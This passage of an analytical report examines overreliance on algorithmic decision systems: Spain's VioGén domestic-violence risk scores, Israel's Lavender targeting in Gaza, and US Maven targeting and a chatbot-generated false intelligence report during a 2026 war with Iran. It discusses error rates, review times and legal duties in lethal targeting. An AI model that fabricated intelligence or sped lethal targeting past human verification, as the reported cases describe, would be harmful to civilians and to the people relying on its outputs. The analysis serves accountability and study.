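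To decide whether the score is worth using, researchers would have to compare it with other ways of choosing whom to protect. If police can protect 10,000 women, researchers would need to estimate how many of the women later attacked would be among those chosen by the score, by officers' unaided judgment, or by the women's own sense of danger. This is difficult because protection prevents some of the predicted attacks, and police cannot ethically withhold it from a control group. But women just above and just below a threshold face nearly the same risk and receive different protection, so the difference in how often they are later attacked would show roughly how much the protection prevents.

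A study of overreliance would also have to check whether the files of murdered women with low scores contained clear warnings that the form did not capture.

Most murdered women had no score because they had made no earlier report. Eticas found that this was true of 347 of the 473 women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026) reports a similar proportion for 2026, 34 of the 47 women killed by late November.

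### What the validation studies found

For the form that preceded the 2019 one, the developers followed 3,907 women who had reported violence between late September and early December 2015, checking for new incidents until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60% of the cases and tested it on the other 40%. Weighting the indicators improved the AUC by only two percentage points, so a plain count of them would have ranked the women almost as well. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén and an author of several of these studies, called it a "simple algorithm" but would not give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula.

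According to ministry figures reported by The Star, 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The rate rises with the risk level, as it should, but testing the score also requires the rates at the higher levels.

These figures count only the harm that women report. A lawyer told Eticas that clients with low scores feel the police have not believed them. If a woman gives up on the police for that reason and her partner attacks her again, the attack will go unreported and her low score will seem correct. Critics describe a similar feedback loop in crime prediction, but this one would come from missing records and support low scores. Eticas did not measure how often this happens.

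In 2019 the ministry added a second scale for the risk of homicide. In the developers' study it flagged 84% of the women whose partners had killed them and 40% of the other women, with an AUC of 0.80. Of the women it flagged, 19% were homicide victims. The published results imply that about one in ten women in the study had been killed, a far higher share than among women who report to the police, so the 19% would be far lower in a police station. Eticas counts 21 killings and 70,723 police reports in the first half of 2021. Even if all 21 women had reported beforehand, only about one flag in 1,600 would concern a woman whose partner went on to kill her. The flag is still useful as a prompt for judges to order a fuller assessment, which is how the system uses it, but police cannot use it to decide whom to guard around the clock.

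*Policía predictiva*, a research poster by Martínez, García and colleagues, cites a 2019 study by López Ossorio and others as evidence that VioGén reduces repeat violence, but adds that outside researchers cannot get the data they need to look for problems. Eticas complains that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped build the system or work for the ministry.

### The Eticas audit

Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but it never took place. Eticas then worked from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence, to interview 31 women who had been through the system. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% said nobody had told them their risk level. Many had answered the questions straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the interview and went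 to hospital. The women came from the foundation's own network, so the percentages may not hold for other women. Their accounts do show how problems with the answers can lead to a wrong score.

The audit's statistics are weaker. Eticas examined 126 women whose partners killed them after an earlier report, and classed 71 of them (56%) as scored too low by VioGén because they had no court protection order. But judges grant those orders, and the data contained no VioGén scores. The New York Times's review also has a figure of 56%, but this is a coincidence because the newspaper counted scores.

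Eticas also claims that the system systematically gave lower scores to women without children. Its evidence is that 6 of 21 such women had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. A gap of that size could be due to chance (p is about 0.1), and it is a gap in judges' orders rather than in scores. Eticas acknowledges elsewhere in the audit that its data reflect the whole system, including the judge's decision.

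### The ministry's defence and the new system

The interior minister has defended VioGén by citing its scale. El Periódico de Ceuta's *El sistema VioGén, modelo de referencia internacional* reports his figures of 720,000 cases monitored and 630,000 personal safety plans, and his remark that there is no room for complacency. These figures measure how much the police have done, not how many attacks they prevented. The ministry also stresses that officers make the final decision. This answers the charge that a machine decides, but it also makes the officer formally responsible if nobody raises a low score.

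The government announced an overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). A new platform, VioGén-2, had been running since October 2024, and the new rules took effect in the middle of 2025. They abolish the lowest level, "no apreciado". The ministry concedes that the name was inappropriate because some women rated at that level later suffered sometimes serious attacks. "Low" now means the risk faced by an average woman among those who report violence, whereas "no apreciado" meant the risk in the general population.

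Several changes address what the women told Eticas. Police must tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and record that they have done so. They should interview her in private, if possible without a time limit. They have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment and should check her account against other sources. The system still uses no machine learning, and officers still cannot lower a score.

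A better label may stop officers from assuming that the lowest result means no risk, but it provides no extra patrols. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports 106,992 active cases. Just over a thousand of these are at high or extreme risk, according to *Más de 100.000 mujeres viven bajo amenaza de la violencia machista* (Diario Sabemos, 2026). That is about 1%, compared with 0.85% in 2021. Madrid's government cited the 1% when it asked for an urgent review of the algorithms in October 2026, according to *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026). The percentage alone cannot show that the thresholds are wrong, because it depends on how many women report and how many the police can protect.

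The validation studies all concern earlier forms, and the ministry is already preparing another. On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister announced a new assessment with indicators for digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026). Lawyers had told Eticas that the old form gave too little weight to violence that leaves no bruises. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the ministry drew on an analysis of dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government will have to introduce the new protocol. Such an analysis can reveal warning signs that the form missed, but to decide how much weight to give them, the ministry also needs to know how often they appear in the cases of women who were not attacked again.

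In November 2026, Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to hand over its records of technical incidents in both versions of VioGén, according to *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026). Those records could show outsiders when the software failed, but not how often officers left a woman's low score unchanged despite having reason to doubt it when the software worked as designed.

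## Israel's Lavender system and the choice of targets in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say the military used scores from a program called Lavender to decide whom to kill in Gaza. They say the program marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and one officer says he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The military denies that software chose its targets. According to the officers, their commanders knew how often Lavender was wrong and decided that the errors were acceptable, which complicates the common criticism that officers trusted the machine too much.

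### What the officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. +972 Magazine, which published the report with the Hebrew site Local Call, was the first to reveal that the program existed.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their family homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to confirm the man's rank from several sources, find his address and establish when he was there. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army allowed every member of Hamas's military wing to be bombed at home. The list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far more than staff could investigate in the old way.

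Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) identifies the probable method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers give the algorithm data on people they already believe to be militants, and it looks for traits they share. It then scores the rest of the population by resemblance to them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists suspicious traits such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. War makes some of these traits common among civilians too, since people who flee their homes change addresses and lose or lend their phones.

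Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the ratings into a list of targets. According to Abraham, Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed with the threshold. A senior officer he calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers to the targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% had been correctly linked to Hamas. The army then approved Lavender for general use. After that, the officers said, they were to treat its choice of a junior militant almost as an order and did not have to look at the underlying intelligence. B. told Abraham, "I had zero added value as a human." He spent about 20 seconds on each target and listened for a male voice, because Hamas has no women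 in its military wing.

Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five for a time, which made it hard to bomb a house with a whole family inside, and then rose again. For a few senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. To save more expensive weapons, it mostly attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which could bring down an entire house.

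Another tool, The Gospel, proposes structures to attack, including tunnels, the homes of suspected militants and what the military calls "power targets". Intelligence analysts cited by Human Rights Watch say these are civilian buildings that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. A third tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of marked people and alerts an officer when one arrives at a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool, and considers phone location too inaccurate to show that a particular person is in a building.

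A strike could miss its target even when Lavender had correctly identified a militant. B. said most of its mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. A check for a male voice cannot catch that error. In other cases, the army destroyed a house when the target was not inside.

### What the reported figures imply

If 10% of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take one person about 206 hours, or a team of 100 about two hours.

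These totals treat the peak number as a fixed list, and they count people Lavender marked, not people the army killed. The 20 seconds is one officer's description of his own work. The error rate comes from a single sample. If that sample contained 400 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 7% and 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as its armed wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data on "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used the term as loosely, more than 10% of those marked were not fighters.

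The error rate would also rise whenever officers lowered the threshold, because the people they added would resemble known militants less closely. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 10% are civilians, and a looser one adds 17,000, of whom 30% are civilians. The full list then contains 7,100 civilians, or 19%. An army that still assumed the original 90% accuracy would have an error rate nearly twice what it expected.

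B. defended the software by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Lavender may have had a lower error rate than officers did, but there are no published figures for the lists they drew up by hand. But they could not have produced nearly as many targets that way. If they had chosen 500 people and been wrong about 20% of them, they would have put 100 civilians on the list, compared with Lavender's 3,700.

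### The military's denial and a new film

In a statement to The Guardian responding to the report, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it does not contain a list of confirmed militants whom the military may attack. The IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

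Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with the public record. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military first used in 2021. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the terms people use for such systems, notes that Israel has also likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet. Even a simple program can determine important outcomes, as Spain's VioGén does with little more than a weighted sum.

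The statement about independent examination is harder to test because it describes what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

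More testimony appeared in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film's directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One described clearing hundreds of strikes on homes where he could hear families going about their lives, and said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports that Abraham told Reuters the expected civilian deaths from a strike could sometimes reach 500. The film adds detail but does not independently confirm the 2024 report, since the directors had already published some of the interviews as news stories.

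On 11 September the IDF "categorically" rejected the film's allegations and objected that nobody could verify whether the anonymous witnesses had served in the military. i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reports that two weeks later a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had worked in the first, with no access to the others. The official could know this only if the military had since identified the witnesses. In October the military also denied that it had let AI select targets or approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026).

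The seven stages could be a good answer to the claim about 20 seconds if a later stage rechecked whether the marked man was a militant. If the later stages covered only the choice of bomb, timing and expected civilian deaths, a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass through all of them. B. described something like this in 2024, when he said his approval was still subject to a collateral damage check.

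### Did officers trust the machine, or did commanders accept its errors?

In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They cite a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin and treat the controversy as outside the scope of their paper.

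The second part of this claim does not support the first. Abraham's report describes commanders who accepted a 10% error rate and officers who moved the threshold. If commanders had decided that the software was accurate enough, they had little reason to require a longer check, so a 20-second review could be a direct result of that decision. The disagreement is about whether analysts examined each person independently. The military could help settle this by publishing how many of Lavender's suggestions its analysts rejected. With a 10% error rate, analysts who properly examined each suggestion should have rejected roughly one in ten, while those who only listened for a male voice would have rejected few besides women.

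Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, gives the more common reading, that human overreliance on AI may already have led to civilian deaths in Gaza. Some of the testimony supports this. B. said that officers checked more thoroughly at first and stopped once they saw that Lavender was usually right, which fits the laboratory finding that people check an aid less when it is consistently accurate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and state power, also argues that Lavender's degree of automation lets operators defer to it and leaves little opportunity to contest its results.

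Most of the officers' account points to a decision by their superiors rather than to overreliance. People who over-rely on a machine usually overestimate it, but these officers knew that about one target in ten was wrong. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. Another argued that verifying a suspected junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in war, and that the army had to live with the resulting errors. An officer who had to approve dozens of targets a day and did not have to open the intelligence file resembles the Patriot crews of 2003 more than the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit, who had the correct readings in front of them. Elish's work on operators suggests that he may still take the blame.

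The demand for targets also came before the army's reliance on Lavender. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, a +972 analysis, Ben Daniel (2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that AI gave leaders the means to carry out a policy they had already chosen and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. This argument is close to the critics' claim that institutions use software as cover.

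The army itself may still have trusted Lavender too much in one respect. The 90% accuracy figure came from a sample taken early in the war. If commanders kept relying on it after officers had lowered the threshold and residents had swapped phones, they no longer knew the error rate they were accepting. Abraham's sources mention no later check.

Even perfect identification would have prevented only a small share of the civilian deaths that the reported rules allowed. If the army carried out 1,000 strikes, each killing the marked man and five civilians in his house, and 100 of the marked men were not militants, the strikes would kill 5,100 civilians. Perfect identification would spare the 100 men and the 500 people killed with them, but 4,500 civilians would still die beside real militants. In this example, 15% of the dead are militants. *The Lavender precedent*, an article on automated kill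 lists, cites a 2025 investigation by Emma Graham-Harrison and Abraham, in which figures from a classified Israeli database implied that 17% of the 53,000 people killed by then were combatants. A figure that low can result from permissive limits on civilian deaths as well as from mistaken identity, so it does not show how often Lavender was wrong.

### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. These rules appear in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the rules binding on every state as customary law. An attack on a lawful target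 is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

None of these rules sets a permitted error rate or a minimum time for a check. "Feasible" generally means what is practicable in the circumstances, so a soldier under fire may act on less information than a staff planning to bomb a house at night. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), international lawyer Taylor Woodcock describes "feasible precautions" and "excessive" harm as open standards that leave commanders discretion. She argues that AI can shape how commanders use that discretion. A staff used to approving targets in seconds may come to regard a ten-minute check as impractical.

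The next table shows the total time needed to check all 37,000 people and how long that would take 100 analysts working 12 hours a day.

| Time spent on each person | Total | Time for 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | About 5 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About 31 days |

Suspected junior militants at home with their families were seldom an immediate threat, so it is difficult to argue that trained analysts could not have spent even ten minutes on each. The analysts did have other work, and an hour might not be enough to investigate a man properly. One intelligence source told Abraham that war leaves no time to investigate every target, but he also argued that junior men were not worth the manpower.

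*The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting*, a legal report, concludes that armies need to slow targeting decisions down and review targets thoroughly to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch objects to the method itself, arguing that scoring people by their resemblance to known militants creates a presumption that they are targets, while the law presumes that they are civilians. Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak go furthest, arguing in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. They discuss the paper in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026).

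Human Rights Watch's objection is strongest if targets are chosen by the score alone. Armies have always inferred group membership from patterns such as who meets whom, and a high score could lawfully prompt an investigation. The 90% confidence figure describes a whole list, whereas the legal test is what the attacker could feasibly have found out about the person in question. That test applies even if, as a defender of Lavender could argue, 90% confidence is better than commanders often have in war. If a man had been given a militant's old phone, listening for long enough to establish who was speaking might have revealed the mistake.

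The IDF points out that the law judges commanders on the information they had before a strike, not on its results. That standard gives more protection to a commander who made an honest mistake about one house than to commanders who knew in advance that about one target in ten was wrong and did not require their staff to check the intelligence behind each one. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, if the officers described it correctly, also replaces the individual judgment of proportionality that the IDF says it makes for every strike.

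## American targeting and intelligence errors in the 2026 war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System helped them do so. One of the buildings they hit was a primary school, where most of the dead were children. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly count overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike, while other officials say commanders ignored warnings that their intelligence was out of date. That spring the military also nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. The ship is the clearer case of overreliance because AI certainly produced the error, whereas nobody has shown that AI proposed the school as a target.

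### What Maven does and who approves a target

Maven grew out of a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google, its first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties. The system now covers most of the steps between collecting intelligence and firing a weapon.

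1. Drones, radar, satellites and written intelligence supply the data.
2. Computer vision algorithms, which developers trained on vast numbers of images and videos, detect objects such as vehicles. Other tools track them and analyse people's routines.
3. Maven brings the results together on one screen. It helps staff identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
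4. Staff review the proposed target. They can also request "target vetting", which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but this step is optional.
5. A commander decides whether to strike.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting. By that description, Maven is a decision support system.

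Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target as soon as an officer accepts it.

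In the best-known claim about Maven's efficiency, about 20 people using it matched the work of a targeting cell of about 2,000. The claim comes from a 2024 CSET study by Emelia Probasco, who compared the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison concerns how much work a staff can do, not how often its targets are wrong.

Such a reduction in staff could leave much less time to review each target. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 people each working twelve hours on 1,000 targets could spend 24 hours of staff time on each target. Twenty people working the same hours could spend about 14 minutes. Software can do part of the work that filled those 24 hours, but a smaller staff is less likely to notice something the software was not built to look for. The number of people who worked on the Iran list is not public, and they had prepared some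 of the targets long before the war.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian city of Minab stood in the same compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once belonged to the base. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

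American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but that tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The Decoder describes the official database, called MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. Iran's navy, which the military believed was using the site, had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon agency responsible for the data.

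When the agency's targeting data is not recent, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with imagery or other data from a second agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries the Times report. But in the weeks before the attack, hundreds of new locations were reportedly added to the list that staff had to check, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* notes, citing The Washington Post.

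The strike happened on a school day. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that teachers began telephoning parents to collect their children after bombs hit Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closed. Some children were still waiting when the strike hit. About ten minutes earlier, one father had collected his son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who told him their own father was on his way.

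Reported death tolls vary, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. Michigan Public (2026) carried the March figure from the American broadcaster NPR. The figure of 168 children comes from Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Source of the figure | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars, from public records and images, in Associated Press | 157 people named: 123 children and 34 adults. Total between 157 and 168 |
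| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| NPR, in Michigan Public | At least 165 |
| Klare | Over 170 |
| O'Connor | 156, including 120 children |

The Airwars count is the most reliable because it identifies individual victims. They include 26 school staff and five parents who had each lost at least one child. That many adults is hard to reconcile with the claim that 168 children and only 14 adults died, and 168 was probably the total for children and adults together. Even by the lowest count, this was one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians since the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

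The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the incident, although a preliminary assessment found it at fault within two weeks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us."

### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*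 (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office from 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. The gap in the records therefore predated the cuts, which removed people whose job was to repair it. A larger team might still have missed one school among hundreds of sites, but it would have been looking for schools, while the staff who developed targets were looking for military sites.

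The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Citron described similar staff cuts in American benefits offices that had automated their decisions.

### Two accounts of the error

Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the unreleased review blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The title of Erfan's summary overstates this by presenting AI as the only cause and the Pentagon as the source of that claim, though the Pentagon has published no findings. Maven cut the time needed to build and vet a target list from hours to minutes. The most specific evidence of overreliance is that some people at Central Command reportedly expected the software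 to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not.

If Central Command's staff skipped a check because no flag appeared, they made an error of omission. The students in Skitka's experiment made the same kind of error, but they had working gauges and knew that their cockpit aid could fail. Central Command's staff may have misunderstood what Maven was designed to check, which would be a failure of training as much as of vigilance.

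Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company has an interest in saying so, but its reply is consistent with the officials' account, since people can expect software to perform a check its makers never promised.

CNN's sources describe almost the opposite failure. They say that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. Two of the sources said this directly contributed to the Minab school strike. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. On this account, commanders overrode a correct alert from the software, which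 is not automation bias.

Both accounts can be true. A warning that an entry is old is much less specific than a warning that the building has become a school, so commanders could have dismissed the first while staff waited for the second, which never came. Age warnings are also much less useful if a large share of targets carry them. If 500 of 1,000 targets carry one and five of those 500 are now civilian sites, a commander who ignores every warning will be right about 99% of the flagged targets but will still approve strikes on five civilian sites.

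Human planners who trusted the same outdated database could have ordered the same strike. The data problem existed before Maven. In the mid-2010s, American targeting data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in Iran largely worked as programmed.

The military's own rules prohibited staff from relying on an old entry without fresh imagery, and public satellite images showed a playground. Spending ten minutes on a recent picture of each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for fourteen people. Staff had been developing targets in Iran for years, so they could have done much of this before the war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable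 to skip target vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted its targets. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), concludes that using outdated intelligence broke the duty to take all feasible precautions, the same duty at issue with Lavender.

The evidence for outdated data and missed checks is stronger than the evidence for overreliance on AI. Several news organisations, citing officials, reported the data failures, whereas the claim about AI rests mainly on what some staff are said to have expected. AI's most likely contribution was speeding up target preparation. Without Maven, Central Command might not have been able to prepare so many targets so quickly, and it would have had to strike fewer or start with those it had checked. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target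 is now "exceedingly small". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington in September. But commanders chose the pace, and they had a military reason to strike many targets early, before Iran could move or use its weapons. That reason was weaker for a fixed target such as a building.

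Blaming AI could also provide the cover the critics describe, by drawing attention away from commanders who ignored warnings and officials who cut the civilian protection staff. There is no evidence that the officials who spoke to Bloomberg had this motive, and they mentioned the staff cuts themselves. The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute by releasing Maven's records for the Minab site, if they show whether the software proposed it as a target, what warnings appeared and who dismissed them.

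### More AI checking after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

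Adding public information may be the most useful of these changes. Software that compares an entry only with others from the same database will not detect that all of them are out of date. A street map that names a school provides an independent check. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error it flags in one operation could reappear in the next unless a person changes the entry.

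Better flags can make people less careful about the targets the software does not flag. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 20 are civilian sites, and staff working without flags find 10 of them.

| How staff use the flags | Civilian sites the software flags | Others that staff find | Civilian sites still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Good flags, staff still check the rest | 16 | 2 | 2 |
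| Good flags, staff stop checking the rest | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Poor flags, staff stop checking the rest | 8 | 0 | 12 |

Good flags reduce the errors even if staff become complacent, but complacency combined with poor flags leaves more civilian sites on the list than before. Central Command could find out which situation it is in by planting known schools and clinics in practice lists and counting how many Maven misses. The example also assumes that commanders remove every flagged site, which is doubtful if CNN's sources are right about the warnings before Minab. In that case, more warnings will not help much unless somebody is held accountable for dismissing them.

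### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

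An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board.

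Officials stopped the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war".

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) repeats the account without independently confirming it. If the account is accurate, the incident meets the definition of overreliance more clearly than Minab does, because the output was wrong, the analyst acted on it, and checking the underlying intelligence was enough to expose the error. It is less clear whether the analyst could see everything the officials later examined, or how much time there was to look.

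The officers who read the report, by contrast, may not have known that a chatbot was involved, and the report's familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Readers normally have reason to place some trust in that format. Writing a report by hand takes time and training, so they can infer that an analyst has sorted through the sources and thought about what they support. A language model can produce the same headings and measured tone from a mistaken answer, so the format is no longer good evidence of that work.

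Suppose that two in every 100 standard reports used to be wrong. If analysts begin issuing another 100 with the help of a chatbot, and 20 of those are wrong, the share of wrong reports rises from 2% to 11%. A reader who sees only the format cannot tell which reports are riskier and will probably keep trusting them all. Detectives in Maryland had a similar problem when the result of a face recognition search, run by someone they didn't know, reached them as a suspect identified by another force. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped here unless the report said how the analyst had produced it.

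A label would help partly by telling readers to look for the original evidence, but readers may stop noticing it if most reports eventually carry one. A link from each claim to the intercept or document behind it would let them check the claim themselves. CNN found that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces, and different organisations use different systems and safety procedures.

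Human review worked in this case, though late. Boarding a Chinese ship could have started a conflict with a nuclear power, so officials had a strong reason to examine this one report closely. The school in Minab, by contrast, was one entry among more than 1,000. A false report that leads only to closer surveillance of a ship might never get the same scrutiny, so this incident does not show how often such reports are wrong.

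### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

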